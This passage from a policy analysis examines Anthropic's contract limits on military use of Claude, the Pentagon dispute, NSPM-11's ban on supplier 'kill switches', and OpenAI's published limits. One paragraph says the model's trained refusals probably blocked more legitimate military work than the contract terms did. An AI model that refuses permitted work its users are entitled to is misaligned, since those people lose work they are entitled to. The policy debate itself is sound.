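The problem would grow with the number of suppliers. At least 21 companies took part in the Army corps' work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to comply with every list. This is a good argument for a common standard, although Congress or the department could make that standard stricter than "any lawful use".

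The claim that Claude is unpredictable helps the department less. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models, so the argument would apply equally to every supplier.

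### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic argued that it knew its product's weaknesses better than the customer did. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave". Language models can make mistaken judgments their developers did not intend, and the danger is greater when they act with little supervision. A supplier can warn of such weaknesses without claiming a veto over military operations, just as a missile maker can warn that its motor fails in extreme cold.

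The comparison supports the limit on autonomous weapons if the warning is correct. No error rate for Claude in such a role seems to be public, so outsiders must largely trust the company's judgment. The comparison also implies that the limit should end once a model is reliable enough.

Surveillance is different because better models would make Anthropic's concern more serious. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If an analyst could lawfully compile a file on one person from public and purchased records in two hours, files on a million people would take 1,000 analysts a working year of 2,000 hours. A thousand copies of a model that needed one minute per file would finish in about 17 hours. Each search might be as lawful as before, but the labour required would no longer make mass searches impractical.

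Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It was therefore refusing to sell its own product for two purposes, which is less than a veto over what the military may do. How much less depends on whether other suppliers could replace Claude. Hegseth said that the department had many other vendors, in which case the refusal restricted it little. He also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and if no rival could match them, the refusal would have restricted the department much more.

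The limits had been in force for about two years when the dispute became public. During that time the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. This is strong evidence that officials did not regard the limits themselves as a security threat, but weaker evidence that the limits would have suited every future mission.

### The June memorandum

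On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. According to Crowell & Moring, it directs agencies to use contract terms to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a somewhat narrower ban that covers only actions taken without prior approval.

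As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act contrary to the memorandum's policies. This can include conduct through subcontractors, according to Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*. Breaking Defense reports that the provision covers companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, but that the memorandum allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model in use at the National Security Agency.

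The Council on Foreign Relations describes the central demand as a ban on "kill switches", with several competing suppliers as a further safeguard. The evidence in California suggests that Anthropic had no such switch for models on the department's systems. A refusal trained into a model before delivery is harder to classify, because it can prevent some uses even though the supplier changes nothing afterwards. If agencies treated every refusal as a breach, they might struggle to find a commercial model that complied.

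### What OpenAI published

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. On 8 July it published principles that cover its existing work for the department. Its contracts bar the use of its technology "for mass domestic surveillance", "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or "for high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says the role of companies like it is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

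On paper, this list looks at least as restrictive as Anthropic's, and OpenAI published it a month after NSPM-11. The list is hard to reconcile with the January order on "any lawful use". The contracts may restate limits that the department already accepts as law or policy, or leave the department to interpret them. The word "direct" might also allow a model to help plan an attack that other software carries out. Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work.

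Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that Google and xAI also work with the military, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI's list suggests that OpenAI shared some of those concerns, or had come to share them by July.

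### Which limits would have stopped an operation?

No public evidence shows that either of Anthropic's two limits ever stopped an operation. The Congressional Research Service found no publicly known use of a frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The military used Claude alongside Maven during the war with Iran, but people approved the targets, so the limit on autonomous warfare would not normally have applied and would not have protected the school in Minab. The limit on surveillance is harder to assess because the government would almost certainly keep any such programme secret.

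Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides were fighting over uses that neither planned. The model's trained refusals probably interfered with more real work than the two contract limits did.

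The contract limits could have mattered later. Suppose the department wanted a language model to direct drones that hunt for radars after jamming has cut the drones' links. Senior officials could approve this under Directive 3000.09, but Anthropic's policy would forbid it, so the department would have to renegotiate or use another model. If an officer instead chose 50 radars and the model only assigned a drone to each, the weapons would be semi-autonomous under US policy because a person had selected every target. It is less clear whether this would count as "lethal autonomous warfare" under the contract, and the parties would need to settle that before the operation.

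### Checks that would remain

If every supplier accepted "any lawful use", commanders would still have to follow the law of war and their ROE, and the Constitution and surveillance statutes would still protect Americans. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, NSPM-11 bars the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders responsible at every level. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances on rights and privacy as "lip service".

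These checks have gaps in the two areas Anthropic cared about. The main check on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, and the department can revise it or waive its senior reviews. If the department relaxed the directive, a supplier bound to "any lawful use" would have no contractual ground to object. As for surveillance, people can hardly challenge a search of their records in court if they never learn of it.

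Anthropic's limits were unusual because the department could not change them alone. A statute would have the same advantage, and elected representatives would have written it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and the bill from Senators Coons and Reed would put reviews of autonomous weapons into law. A commander could not amend a statute during an operation either, but Congress could let a named official grant exceptions and require a report on each one. The commander would then take an urgent request to a government official instead of to a company.
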